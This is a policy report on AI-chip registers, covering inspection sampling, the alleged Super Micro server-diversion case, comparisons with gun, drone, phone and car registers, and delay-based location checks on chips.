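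To find false entries, inspectors have to look at chips. They can't look at all of them, so they take a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, one check has a probability of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong. The probability that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. The chance is almost the same whether the register holds 100,000 chips or 20 million, so even a large register needs few checks. But 1 per cent of 20 million is 200,000 chips, enough for one of the largest training clusters. Officials should therefore start with the number of missing chips that would worry them and use it to work out the fraction the sample must be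 able to detect.

Fist and Grunewald did this for a stock of 1 million exported chips and found that, if 10,000 were missing, 229 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one of them. Repeating the checks every six months would take about 460 a year. The table applies their formula to other cases.

| Registered chips | Missing chips | Share missing | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one |
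|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 229 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,300 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,600 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 0.005% | 46,000 |

Sampling can therefore detect the loss of a large cluster but is a poor way to detect the loss of a small one. To detect 16 missing chips, the threshold in the MIRI draft treaty, inspectors would have to check more than 2.5 million of the 20 million chips.

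Officials could make fewer checks by concentrating on risky owners. If all 10,000 missing chips were among the million registered to the riskiest owners, 229 checks there would be about as likely to find one as 4,600 across the whole register. Fist and Grunewald suggest checking trusted cloud companies less often for this reason. The saving depends on whether officials trust the right owners.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose each chip at random from the whole register, and that they can tell a genuine chip from a substitute. Real inspections can easily break the first assumption, because it is convenient to check many chips at one site. If one of 100 equally sized data centres had secretly sold all its chips, 300 checks spread at random across all the centres would detect this 95 per cent of the time, but 300 checks at three randomly chosen centres would detect it only 3 per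 cent of the time.

### The Super Micro case

American prosecutors allege a scheme that would have made both assumptions false. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun. The company is not a defendant.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

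The buyer still had to show auditors the servers it was supposed to own. According to the prosecutors, the defendants filled its storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the real machines. They displayed some at a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and prepared them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

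In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

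If the allegations are true, a register based on serial numbers would not have exposed the scheme. The buyer could have filed an entry for every server, so the totals would have balanced, and an inspector would have found that the stickers matched the register. The buyer also knew which warehouse to prepare. A random sample from a worldwide register could still have included these servers, but the dummies would already have been in place.

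If an inspector recognises a substitute with probability *q*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of chips missing and inspectors who recognise one dummy in ten, 300 checks would find a gap only 26 per cent of the time. Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 checks, and if the dummies were perfect, no number of checks would be enough. Inspectors would do better to improve the test than to carry out ten times as many checks.

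### Inspections that a dummy would fail

Avellar and Grunewald rate the available methods by how reliably they would detect violations by front companies, smuggling brokers and well-resourced groups linked to a state. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and do not come from trials.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample through sales and shipping documents | Low | Low |
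| Screening customers and their owners | Medium | Low |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, mainly during installation |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate |
| Visit to the site | High | High |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Moderate |

The Super Micro allegations suggest that the high rating for site visits is too generous unless inspectors do more than read labels. Avellar and Grunewald want them to confirm the identity of everyone who represents the owner, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should also look for disturbed stickers and test whether the equipment works. Visits may be unannounced, which would help a great deal against the use of dummies, since preparing thousands of them takes time. Abroad, American inspectors may first need an agreement with the host government, and the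 more people who have to approve a visit, the harder it is to keep it a surprise.

The best test is to switch on a sample of chips and request an attestation of identity from each, which an empty case can't provide. A more elaborate dummy could relay the request over the internet to the genuine chip in another country and return the reply, so inspectors would have to disconnect the server from outside networks and use their own equipment. They would also need power and cooling, which an ordinary warehouse may not have. An owner who keeps thousands of expensive servers in boxes for months should have to explain why.

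Video inspections are cheaper but less convincing. An auditor can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to play an old recording or an AI-generated feed, but a good dummy still looks the same on camera as real hardware.

BIS could also use random return requests, which bring the chips to inspectors. It would pick serial numbers from the register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check each chip's identity and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small, since data centres already replace about nine chips in every 2,000 each year because of faults. Fist and Grunewald's sampling rate would add one more chip to those nine.

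That low rate also helps the smuggler. Someone who had diverted 10,000 chips would receive about five requests a year. A single chip fits in hand luggage, and a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler might be able to fetch the requested chip and post it from the correct country before a 48-hour deadline. Fist and Grunewald assume that this would be impractical or easy to detect. A 24-hour deadline would make that assumption more plausible. Requesting 50 chips at once from an owner under suspicion would also help, because customs officers are more likely to notice a crate than a single chip.

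### Hardware that was never on the register

Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by inspecting registered ones. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because they concentrated on checking facilities in a fixed, mechanical way. Their agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

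At first, the largest group of unregistered chips would be those already sold and in use when the rule takes effect. To find them, the registrar could start with manufacturers' sales records. American exporters must keep records for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026), so in 2026 these should still identify the first buyers of most modern chips sold abroad. The registrar could ask each buyer to account for the chips or name the next owner. Large cloud companies could probably answer within weeks. Chips that had passed through several small resellers would take much longer to trace, and some could not be traced past a company that no longer existed.

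A government also has to decide how to treat owners who register late. If it fined them, people with chips of doubtful legality would not register. A grace period without penalties would bring in more of these owners, but it would also mean forgiving some earlier offences. BIS has already been lenient towards existing hardware in its May 2026 guidance, which lets genuine data-centre operators keep using the advanced chips they hold if they otherwise follow export rules.

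Second-hand sales create another gap if small owners are exempt. Fist and Grunewald suggest exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while that part of the market remains small. A covert buyer could collect a thousand chips from 125 such owners. To close this gap, the rule would have to require the larger buyer to register exempt chips and the original seller to keep a record of where they went. Neither duty would stop a determined buyer, but if the police later found one of the chips, its serial number would lead them to its last known owner and the sales that followed.

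Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme have no such trail. An American register could not require Huawei to report its production for Chinese customers. The same is largely true of American chips after a lawful sale to China. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that BIS has almost no leverage over Nvidia's H200 chips once they are in China, and must rely on Chinese companies to follow the licence conditions.

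For chips within a government's reach, electricity use can reveal that a site has more or fewer chips than it registered. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, 5,000 busy H100s draw about 6 megawatts. A site that has registered 5,000 and draws 12 megawatts may have another 5,000 unregistered chips, although ordinary servers could also explain the difference. If it draws 1 megawatt, its chips are probably idle or missing. Dummy servers would not hide the gap, because they draw no power. This comparison works best for large sites, because the power used by 16 chips is hard to distinguish from that used by other equipment in an office building.

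Sellers can use sales records to spot suspicious buyers earlier. The front company in the Super Micro case accounted for about 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). At roughly $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, which would need around 60 megawatts. A customer of that size should be able to name its data centres and produce an electricity contract. Asking for these before delivery would have been cheaper than inspecting a warehouse afterwards, and the answers would have been harder to fake than a sticker.

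Repair records can also reveal errors in the register, because a chip's entry is probably wrong if someone other than its registered owner sends it for service. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which may push owners of smuggled chips towards independent repairers. The register would get more information from these repairers if they had to check serial numbers before accepting work.

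### The people who would do the checking

BIS is the obvious agency to run an American register, but it is small. Its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in July that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for the 2026 financial year, with 25 officials stationed abroad. He asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad in 2027. A House funding bill would give the whole bureau the $450 million it requested, $215 million more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* (2026).

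There are even fewer investigators. BIS had fewer than 200 special agents, according to reporting by The Atlantic summarised in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Former officials said that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the commerce secretary. The department confirmed the temporary assignments and cited threats against him. In November 2026 the department's inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

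The bureau completed 1,840 checks on buyers and users in the 2025 financial year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, across 73 countries. For chips alone, detecting 10,000 missing among 20 million with 90 per cent confidence in each half-year would take about 9,200 checks a year.

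Return requests could make that affordable. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a programme with 33 staff could handle up to 30,000 chips a year, for a fixed cost of about $11 million plus $200 per inspection. At those 2023 prices, 9,200 checks would cost about $13 million, around a tenth of the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. Site visits to test chips while powered on would cost far more, so BIS would have to reserve them for owners who failed a cheaper check or could not explain their electricity use.

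Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the routine work to private auditors accredited by BIS, although no such system exists yet. Auditors could count chips and test keys, but only the government can search a building, seize records or prosecute, and its investigators are already busy. In its 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) reported an average of 26 cases for each agent, with another 19 leads waiting. Unless Congress pays for more agents, many of the suspicious entries in a register would also have to wait.

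## What registers of other privately owned devices achieved

A shortage of investigators matters less if most owners register without being chased. Governments have tried to achieve this for guns, drones, phones and cars, with very different results. They succeeded with cars and phones, largely because an owner who doesn't register may soon lose the use of the device. Guns and AI chips, however, work equally well whether or not they are registered.

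### Canada's rifles and shotguns

Canada began registering handguns in 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns (long guns) and gave owners until 1 January 2003 to register them. Owners also needed a licence. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) took over the programme in 2006, and its *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) reported 6.5 million long guns and almost 2 million licence holders.

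The programme became notorious for its cost. In 1995 the government told Parliament to expect a net cost of C$2 million, according to *The long-gun registry* (2006), a release by Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada under a later government that wanted to abolish the register. By March 2005 the net cost, including licensing, had reached C$946 million, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). Computer systems were a major expense. Developers started on the second system before the legislation it depended on was in place, and its expected cost rose to at least C$90 million, about a third of it due to delays.

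Running the register was much cheaper. The RCMP planned to spend C$22.3 million on registration in 2008–09, or about C$3 per gun. Dropping long guns would have saved C$1.6 million to C$4 million a year, according to a study for the RCMP described in the Maclean's article *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*. The saving would have been small, presumably because the handgun register would still have needed staff and computers.

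Many of the entries were wrong. Officials wanted as many guns as possible on the register before the deadline, so they accepted owners' own descriptions and planned to correct them when the guns changed hands. After October 2004, almost 142,000 registered guns went to new owners and had their first check. The checks corrected the make on 12 per cent of certificates, the firing mechanism on 9 per cent and the serial number on 3 per cent. Only 0.1 per cent of guns were in the wrong legal class, so the errors rarely affected which licence an owner needed, but they mattered more to a detective trying to identify a particular gun. The RCMP later used software that rejected descriptions of models that did not exist, and reported that the error rate had fallen from 2 to 1 per cent.

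Nobody had a reliable compliance rate. The agency in charge estimated that almost 90 per cent of owners had obtained a licence by 2003–04, then stopped publishing the estimate because the data behind it were becoming outdated. Owners also had until 2003 to re-register 1.2 million handguns and other tightly controlled weapons from the old register. More than three years later, the Auditor General of Canada found that they had not re-registered about half of them. Many of the old records were out of date, so some of these guns may no longer have existed. Officials could still look up the old entries but couldn't tell which were accurate.

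Compliance probably got worse after 2006, when the government began offering repeated amnesties to long-gun owners while trying to abolish the register. People the RCMP interviewed generally believed the amnesties meant they no longer had to register. The RCMP also acknowledged that many guns bought for crime never entered the register. It traced about 3,500 guns a year and found that a high percentage had come into the country illegally.

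Police queried the register about 425,000 times in 2003 and 2.5 million times in 2007. In one case, a man had reportedly threatened to kill a co-worker, and officers knew from the register to look for nine long guns and recovered all nine. But in another, a family asked police to remove a suicidal relative's guns, and the officers also found unregistered ones. Some officers told the evaluators that they always assumed there was a gun in the house, so the register made no difference to them.

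It is much less clear whether the register saved lives. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) compared deaths with and without guns between 1981 and 2016. The gun laws of the period were not associated with a lower overall rate of male suicide, partly because some men used other methods instead. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* finds no measurable effect on homicide either, and disputes a review by Greenberg and colleagues that reported a trend towards fewer deaths. These studies concern packages of laws that included background checks, licensing and training, so they cannot isolate the effect of the register.

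According to the RCMP, a Canadian law ended the registration of long guns in April 2012, and Quebec went to court over it. Handguns still had to be registered.

### New Zealand's register after three years

New Zealand already licensed gun owners but did not know what guns most of them had. It opened a register in June 2023 and gave licence holders five years to register their guns, free of charge. But anyone who buys a gun has 30 days to register it and every other gun they hold, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry*. Applying for a new licence also triggers registration. This spreads out the work and starts with owners who are already in contact with a dealer or official.

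By 22 June 2026, 138,115 of the 219,955 firearms licence holders, or 63 per cent, had registered 683,435 guns, according to New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The share had reached two-thirds by the July edition of the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Pānui* (2026). The police expect the register to hold 1.1 million guns by mid-2028 if owners keep registering at the same pace.

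That may be optimistic, because the remaining owners are mostly people who have not bought a gun or renewed a licence since 2023. On average, about 28 per cent of the remaining owners registered each year. At that rate, about 81 per cent of licence holders would be registered by the deadline. A peak in licence renewals in 2026 should help. Requiring owners to register when they buy ammunition would bring in even more of them. That requirement was due to start in June 2025, but the minister responsible preferred to wait until December 2026 so that trust in the register could improve, according to the New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Purchase of ammunition as an activating circumstance*.

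New Zealand's firearms register has cost far less than Canada's. It cost NZ$10.4 million to set up, and the Firearms Safety Authority forecast running costs of about NZ$9 million for 2025–26, or NZ$13 per gun registered so far.

Accuracy has again been a problem. Staff have had to correct or update about one entry in three, according to the Firearms Safety Authority, and about 1.7 per cent of guns appear twice. Some duplicates arise because the owner of a gun and the person storing it both register it, and others because a buyer enters a registered gun as a new one instead of asking for a transfer. At licence renewals, staff look inside owners' gun safes and compare the contents with the register. Canada relied on volunteers for most of its checks and did about a fifth of them by telephone.

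The effect on crime is still uncertain. A Ministry of Justice review found early signs that the register contributes to public safety, according to the Firearms Safety Authority (2025). The review also concluded that preventing just two deaths a year would justify the register. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible, called this "speculative and unsupported by evidence", according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025).

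The 63 per cent figure also leaves out owners without a licence, who worry the police most. New Zealand police seized 6,760 guns in 2025, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'Definite increase'*. Of these, 87 were 3D-printed, compared with two in 2022. A register cannot list a gun that somebody printed at home. It should be more useful against straw buyers, licence holders who buy guns legally and pass them to unlicensed people, because an official can ask the buyer to produce the guns.

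A regulator separate from the police has run New Zealand's firearms system since September 2026. McKee argues in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that owners are more likely to comply and report problems if they trust the regulator.

### American machine guns

The National Firearms Act of 1934 created a federal register of machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled shotguns and a few similar weapons. The manufacturer or importer makes the first entry. Every later sale or gift needs an approved application and an updated entry, and the owner must keep the approved form as proof. By 2007 the register covered almost 2 million weapons, according to *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

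Congress treated existing weapons much more harshly than Canada or New Zealand did. In 1968 it gave owners a single 30-day amnesty to register them. Any weapon left unregistered became contraband. Its owner could never register it and had to surrender it. In 1986 Congress also stopped civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns.

The two laws gave owners a strong reason to keep their registration papers in order. The supply of legal machine guns is fixed, so a registered one is valuable, while no law-abiding buyer will take an unregistered one. But a permanent deadline also leaves late owners with no safe way to come forward. Someone who finds a grandfather's unregistered machine gun in the attic can only surrender it or hide it. Nobody knows how many such guns there are, so the register's compliance rate can't be calculated.

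Even this small and strict register contained many mistakes. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General surveyed 299 inspectors who compared the register with dealers' stock, and 46.5 per cent reported finding a discrepancy always or most of the time. The survey doesn't show what share of entries was wrong, because one bad entry is enough to cause a discrepancy in a large inventory. Of the inspectors, 44.4 per cent said the register was at fault always or most of the time, and only 2 per cent said the dealer was at fault most of the time.

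Some of the faults came from old software, which could create two records for one weapon or show the wrong owner. If several weapons were on one form, changing the entry for one changed them all. An online application system might have prevented some of these errors, but the agency suspended the project for lack of money after estimating that it needed another $14 million.

The inspector general found no case in which an error had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution. It helped that a dealer could usually settle a discrepancy by producing the approved paper form. About one discrepancy in four needed further research by the registry's staff, who had a backlog of 61 inspection reports. An automatic penalty would be much riskier, because if a chip stops working due to a wrong entry, its owner suffers the loss before anyone checks the paperwork.

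### Drones and their electronic licence plates

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, began requiring hobbyists to register small drones in 2015. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not impose the requirement because a 2012 law barred it from making new rules for model aircraft. The FAA then offered hobbyists refunds and let them delete their entries. Congress restored the requirement in a defence bill in December 2017. Official estimates based on registrations show about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

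A drone's registration number is of little use to police watching it from the ground, so the FAA introduced Remote ID, a radio signal that gives the drone's identity and position. The FAA originally proposed that drones also send this information over the internet, so that officials could follow them from anywhere. It dropped that requirement from its final rule in 2021 because it had not anticipated many of the practical difficulties. Drones now only have to broadcast over short-range radio, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so only someone nearby can pick up the signal.

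The results have been disappointing. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting, and that receivers were reliable only within a mile. The underlying report is *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, a group of universities that placed receivers near airports and other aviation sites. These receivers cannot detect a drone that isn't broadcasting, so the shares probably rely on comparisons with registration data. Registered drones that weren't flown that year could then be counted as noncompliant, and true compliance may be somewhat better.

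Compliance depends heavily on whether the manufacturer or the owner has to do the work. Many new drones have Remote ID built in. The owner of an older drone can buy and attach a separate transmitter, but the firm Rupprecht Law found that owners very rarely do so. By its count, about 62 per cent of registered aircraft of four makes appeared not to comply. It suspects that many operators don't know about the Remote ID rule.

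For years, police could do little with the signals. The GAO found in 2024 that state and local police knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them direct access to owners' details. According to the GAO's later updates, the FAA had built a tool to give police this access by January 2026, five years after the final rule. The tool linked the signals to the register, and the FAA demonstrated it to police that March. The GAO still listed the Department of Homeland Security's companion app as unfinished.

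Remote ID also depends on the pilot's cooperation, because someone who plans to drop drugs into a prison can build a drone without a transmitter. The system is most useful against careless hobbyists. They may cause most of the problems near airports, but they are not the people security services worry about.

### Phones that lose their service

A mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number called an IMEI. When the phone connects to a mast, the network can check this number against a list of stolen or illegal devices and refuse service to any phone on it. Pakistan and Turkey use national registers of this kind to enforce import rules. If someone brings a phone from abroad and does not register it and pay the charges within a set period, the networks cut it off. India's register mainly blocks lost and stolen phones, so that a thief cannot restore service by switching to another network.

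These registers need almost no inspectors, because a handful of network operators check every phone automatically and cut off service if the owner has ignored the rule. Apart from phones still in their grace period, every phone with service has a number the network accepts. Pakistan avoided a backlash from existing users by letting phones already on the networks keep working.

The main weakness is that an IMEI is not secret. An owner can display it by typing a short code, and repair shops can write a new one into some models. A smuggler can therefore copy the number of a registered phone into thousands of unregistered ones. High import charges encourage this because they make a cloned phone much cheaper than a legal one.

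An operator can detect some cloned phones when one identification number appears in two cities at the same time, or when a number that belongs to an old model comes from a phone with newer features. But it can't easily tell which phone is genuine, and if it blocks the number, it also cuts off the honest owner. Pakistan and Turkey have responded by pairing a duplicated number with one subscriber's line. The phone then works only with that line, so other copies are useless. India has made it a crime to alter the number.

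An AI chip with a well-protected secret key would be much harder to clone than a phone, because a copy without the key would fail attestation. But the penalty used for phones, cutting off service, is harder to apply to AI chips. A phone loses much of its usefulness without mobile service, though it still works over Wi-Fi. An AI cluster needs fast connections between its own chips, but its owner can train a model without connecting to the public internet, and internet providers do not check the identity of chips in a customer's building.

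### Cars and the value of a title

Most drivers register their cars without much thought. The manufacturer stamps an identity number on each car, the dealer usually files the first registration, and the authorities issue a plate. Anyone can see whether a car has a plate, and a police officer or camera can check it in seconds. Owners have to renew the registration periodically, which exposes old errors in the record, and in many places they need insurance or a safety inspection to renew.

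Owners also benefit from the paperwork. In the United States, a car's title is an official document that shows who owns the car and whether a lender has a claim on it. Both sides have reasons to report a sale. A careful buyer will not pay full price without a title, and the seller wants the record changed to avoid receiving the new owner's fines.

Criminals still evade the system with stolen or copied plates. A plate copied from a similar car may work for some time, but the genuine owner starts receiving fines and complains, which alerts the authorities to the clone. A chip register would mostly lack such complaints, since the owner of a copied entry would suffer no harm and might never know.

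Cars usually have to be registered if they are driven on public roads. A farmer can often drive a truck without plates on a private field, where no camera will record it. AI chips are used entirely on private property.

### What AI chips have in common with these devices

| Register | How many comply | Main reason to comply | Who is most likely to be missing | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
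| Canadian long guns, until 2012 | No reliable figure | Penalties and approval of sales | Criminals with smuggled guns | Approval of sales within one country |
| New Zealand guns | 63% of licence holders after three years | Purchases and licence renewals | People without a licence | Registration at purchase or repair |
| American machine guns | Unknown | Registered guns keep their value | Owners who missed the 1968 amnesty | A title that buyers and lenders demand |
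| American drones | About half of commercial and a third of recreational drones broadcast | Built-in transmitter | Owners of older drones and people planning crimes | Identity keys built in at the factory |
| Phones in Pakistan and Turkey | Nearly all phones with service, including clones | Networks cut off unregistered phones | Owners of cloned phones | None at present |
| Cars | Most cars on public roads | Visible plates, insurance and proof of ownership | Criminals with false plates | Proof of ownership, but nothing visible |

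Non-compliance with gun registers was clearly concentrated among the owners who mattered most. A robber needs only one gun, so a register that covers 95 per cent of guns can miss nearly all the robbers. A register of AI chips is less exposed to this problem. A thousand unregistered chips scattered among a thousand owners pose little threat, because the owners would have to bring them together or link them to train a large model. A covert owner has to hide thousands of purchases, as well as the building and power supply. This advantage shrinks as better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

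The small number of chip manufacturers also helps. Canada's worst errors came from asking millions of people to describe their own property. If manufacturers make the first entries, owners only have to confirm them. Accurate entries would matter a great deal for inspections. Suppose 10,000 chips are missing from a register of 20 million, and officials check 4,600 chips to detect this. They should expect to find two or three of the missing ones. If 3 per cent of serial numbers were also wrong, as in Canada's checks, they would find about 138 innocent errors too. Inspectors would soon treat a mismatch as routine, as the American machine-gun inspectors apparently did. If only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the sample would contain about half an innocent error on average.

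Cost should be a minor objection. Even Canada's badly managed programme cost only roughly C$135 per gun by 2005, and the same amount per chip would add well under 1 per cent to the price of a $40,000 chip. Inspections are also more practical for chips than for guns. New Zealand's staff check about five guns in each safe they inspect, while one visit to a large data centre could cover tens of thousands of chips. The large cloud companies also have known addresses and a lot to lose from a conviction.

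A register of AI chips would face a different political risk from Canada's gun register. Canada's almost 2 million licensed gun owners were a large group of voters, and the register became an election issue. Few voters own a cluster of AI chips, but the companies that own them can afford lobbyists and lawyers. The drone case also shows that one hobbyist with a good legal argument can stop a register for months. A government should settle its legal authority before it spends money on software.

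Resale abroad is a bigger problem for chips than for most of these devices. A car taken to another country usually needs new plates to use the roads there, so that country has its own reason to register it. A government that wants AI chips may prefer not to ask where they came from. Canada had trouble tracking even imported guns. The RCMP found that border officers did not record the serial numbers of guns that businesses imported, so nobody could compare those shipments with later registrations. To track exports, a chip register would need matching records from both countries, and a hostile importing country would not supply its own.

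Remote use causes a further problem because the person who uses a chip may never see it. A driver is normally in the car, and a drone's pilot is usually nearby. A chip in Malaysia may belong to a finance company, sit in another firm's building and run work for a customer in China. If each firm thinks it must register the chip, the register will contain duplicates like New Zealand's, and if each thinks another firm will do it, the chip will be missing. The rule should make one party, preferably the legal owner, responsible for registering the chip and naming the site operator and the main customers.

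The most serious difference is that an unregistered chip can run without any official or camera seeing it and without any network blocking it. Some companies could partly make up for this. Manufacturers could refuse to repair or update chips that lack a valid entry, and insurers could refuse to cover them. Lenders already accept AI chips as security for loans, and a law could let them enforce such a claim only if the chips were registered. These measures would give an ordinary company good commercial reasons to keep its entries correct, which most gun owners in Canada never had.

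They would do much less against covert owners. Someone who bought smuggled chips with cash doesn't need a loan, can go without insurance and may find an independent repairer. Electricity companies are harder to avoid, but they can measure only how much power a building uses, not which chips are using it. To cut off an unregistered chip as reliably as a network cuts off a phone, the authorities would need a way to disable the chip itself.

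## Checking where registered hardware is

Officials would have to know where a chip was before they could disable it for being in the wrong country. The register holds only the address that the owner reported. A location check tests that address by timing the chip's replies. It needs no inspector and can run every day on every chip with a network connection. But it doesn't show who is using the chip, and a customer on another continent can rent it remotely.

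### The scale of smuggling

Most of the pressure for location checks comes from the smuggling of American chips into China. Nobody has a reliable count of these chips. CNAS estimated about 100,000 for 2024, but the number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Supporters of chip tracking tend to use a higher number, such as the 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Erich Grunewald has estimated that smuggled chips make up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models.

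Nvidia has long played the problem down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In October 2026 the company conceded that some had occurred but said the amount was very small compared with the computing power China already had, Infobae reports. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026)). He said the leaks came several sales later, from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

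Nvidia's October comparison counted only the diversion found by authorities and journalists, which is presumably less than the true amount. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough test of the comparison. They show Chinese companies with about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. A hundred thousand smuggled chips in one year would add about a tenth to that. If the true number were 20,000, Nvidia would be nearly right. But the Super Micro defendants alone allegedly diverted servers holding about 10,000 chips within a few weeks, so the low end of the range looks unlikely.

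### Timing the reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a chip, because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and an owner could fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) compared several alternatives and found that measuring delay was the most promising. The check has four steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock.
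2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key in the register.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion is:

greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the signing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much nearer, since cables bend and network equipment adds delays.

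Suppose an owner registered a chip in Singapore but moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. A landmark in Singapore would normally receive a local chip's reply within a millisecond or two. A reply from Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, however good the connection. If the landmark accepted only replies that arrived within 10 milliseconds, the chip would always fail the check. A dummy server in Singapore that relayed each challenge to the real chip would fail too, because the relayed signal would have to travel the same distance.

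An owner can add delay, by holding back the reply or sending it on a roundabout route, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. For this reason, officials should require a chip to show that it is close to the place on its register entry, not that it is far from China. If they only asked for distance from China, a chip in Shenzhen could wait 50 milliseconds before answering a landmark in Hong Kong and appear to be as much as 5,000 km away. An owner who delayed the replies to every landmark would only make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide.

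Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could also use private high-speed cables to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This would fool officials who estimated distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the physical limit. Assuming the speed of light in fibre is not quite safe either, because radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300,000 km per second. At that speed, a 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of up to 1,500 km. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

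The size of that circle matters most near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within about one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. CAIS Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km), which seems possible close to a landmark but unlikely everywhere. AI Frontiers cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, but if 500 were spaced evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each would have to cover a circle about 300 km in radius. Regulators would do better to put landmarks near large data centres and in countries with a lot of smuggling. They would also have to protect the landmarks, since anyone who took control of one could falsify its measurements.

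The cost is small by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. In their summary, Brass and Aarne give a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. Even the highest estimate is about what BIS would pay for 9,200 return requests a year, and the landmarks could test every connected chip instead of a sample.

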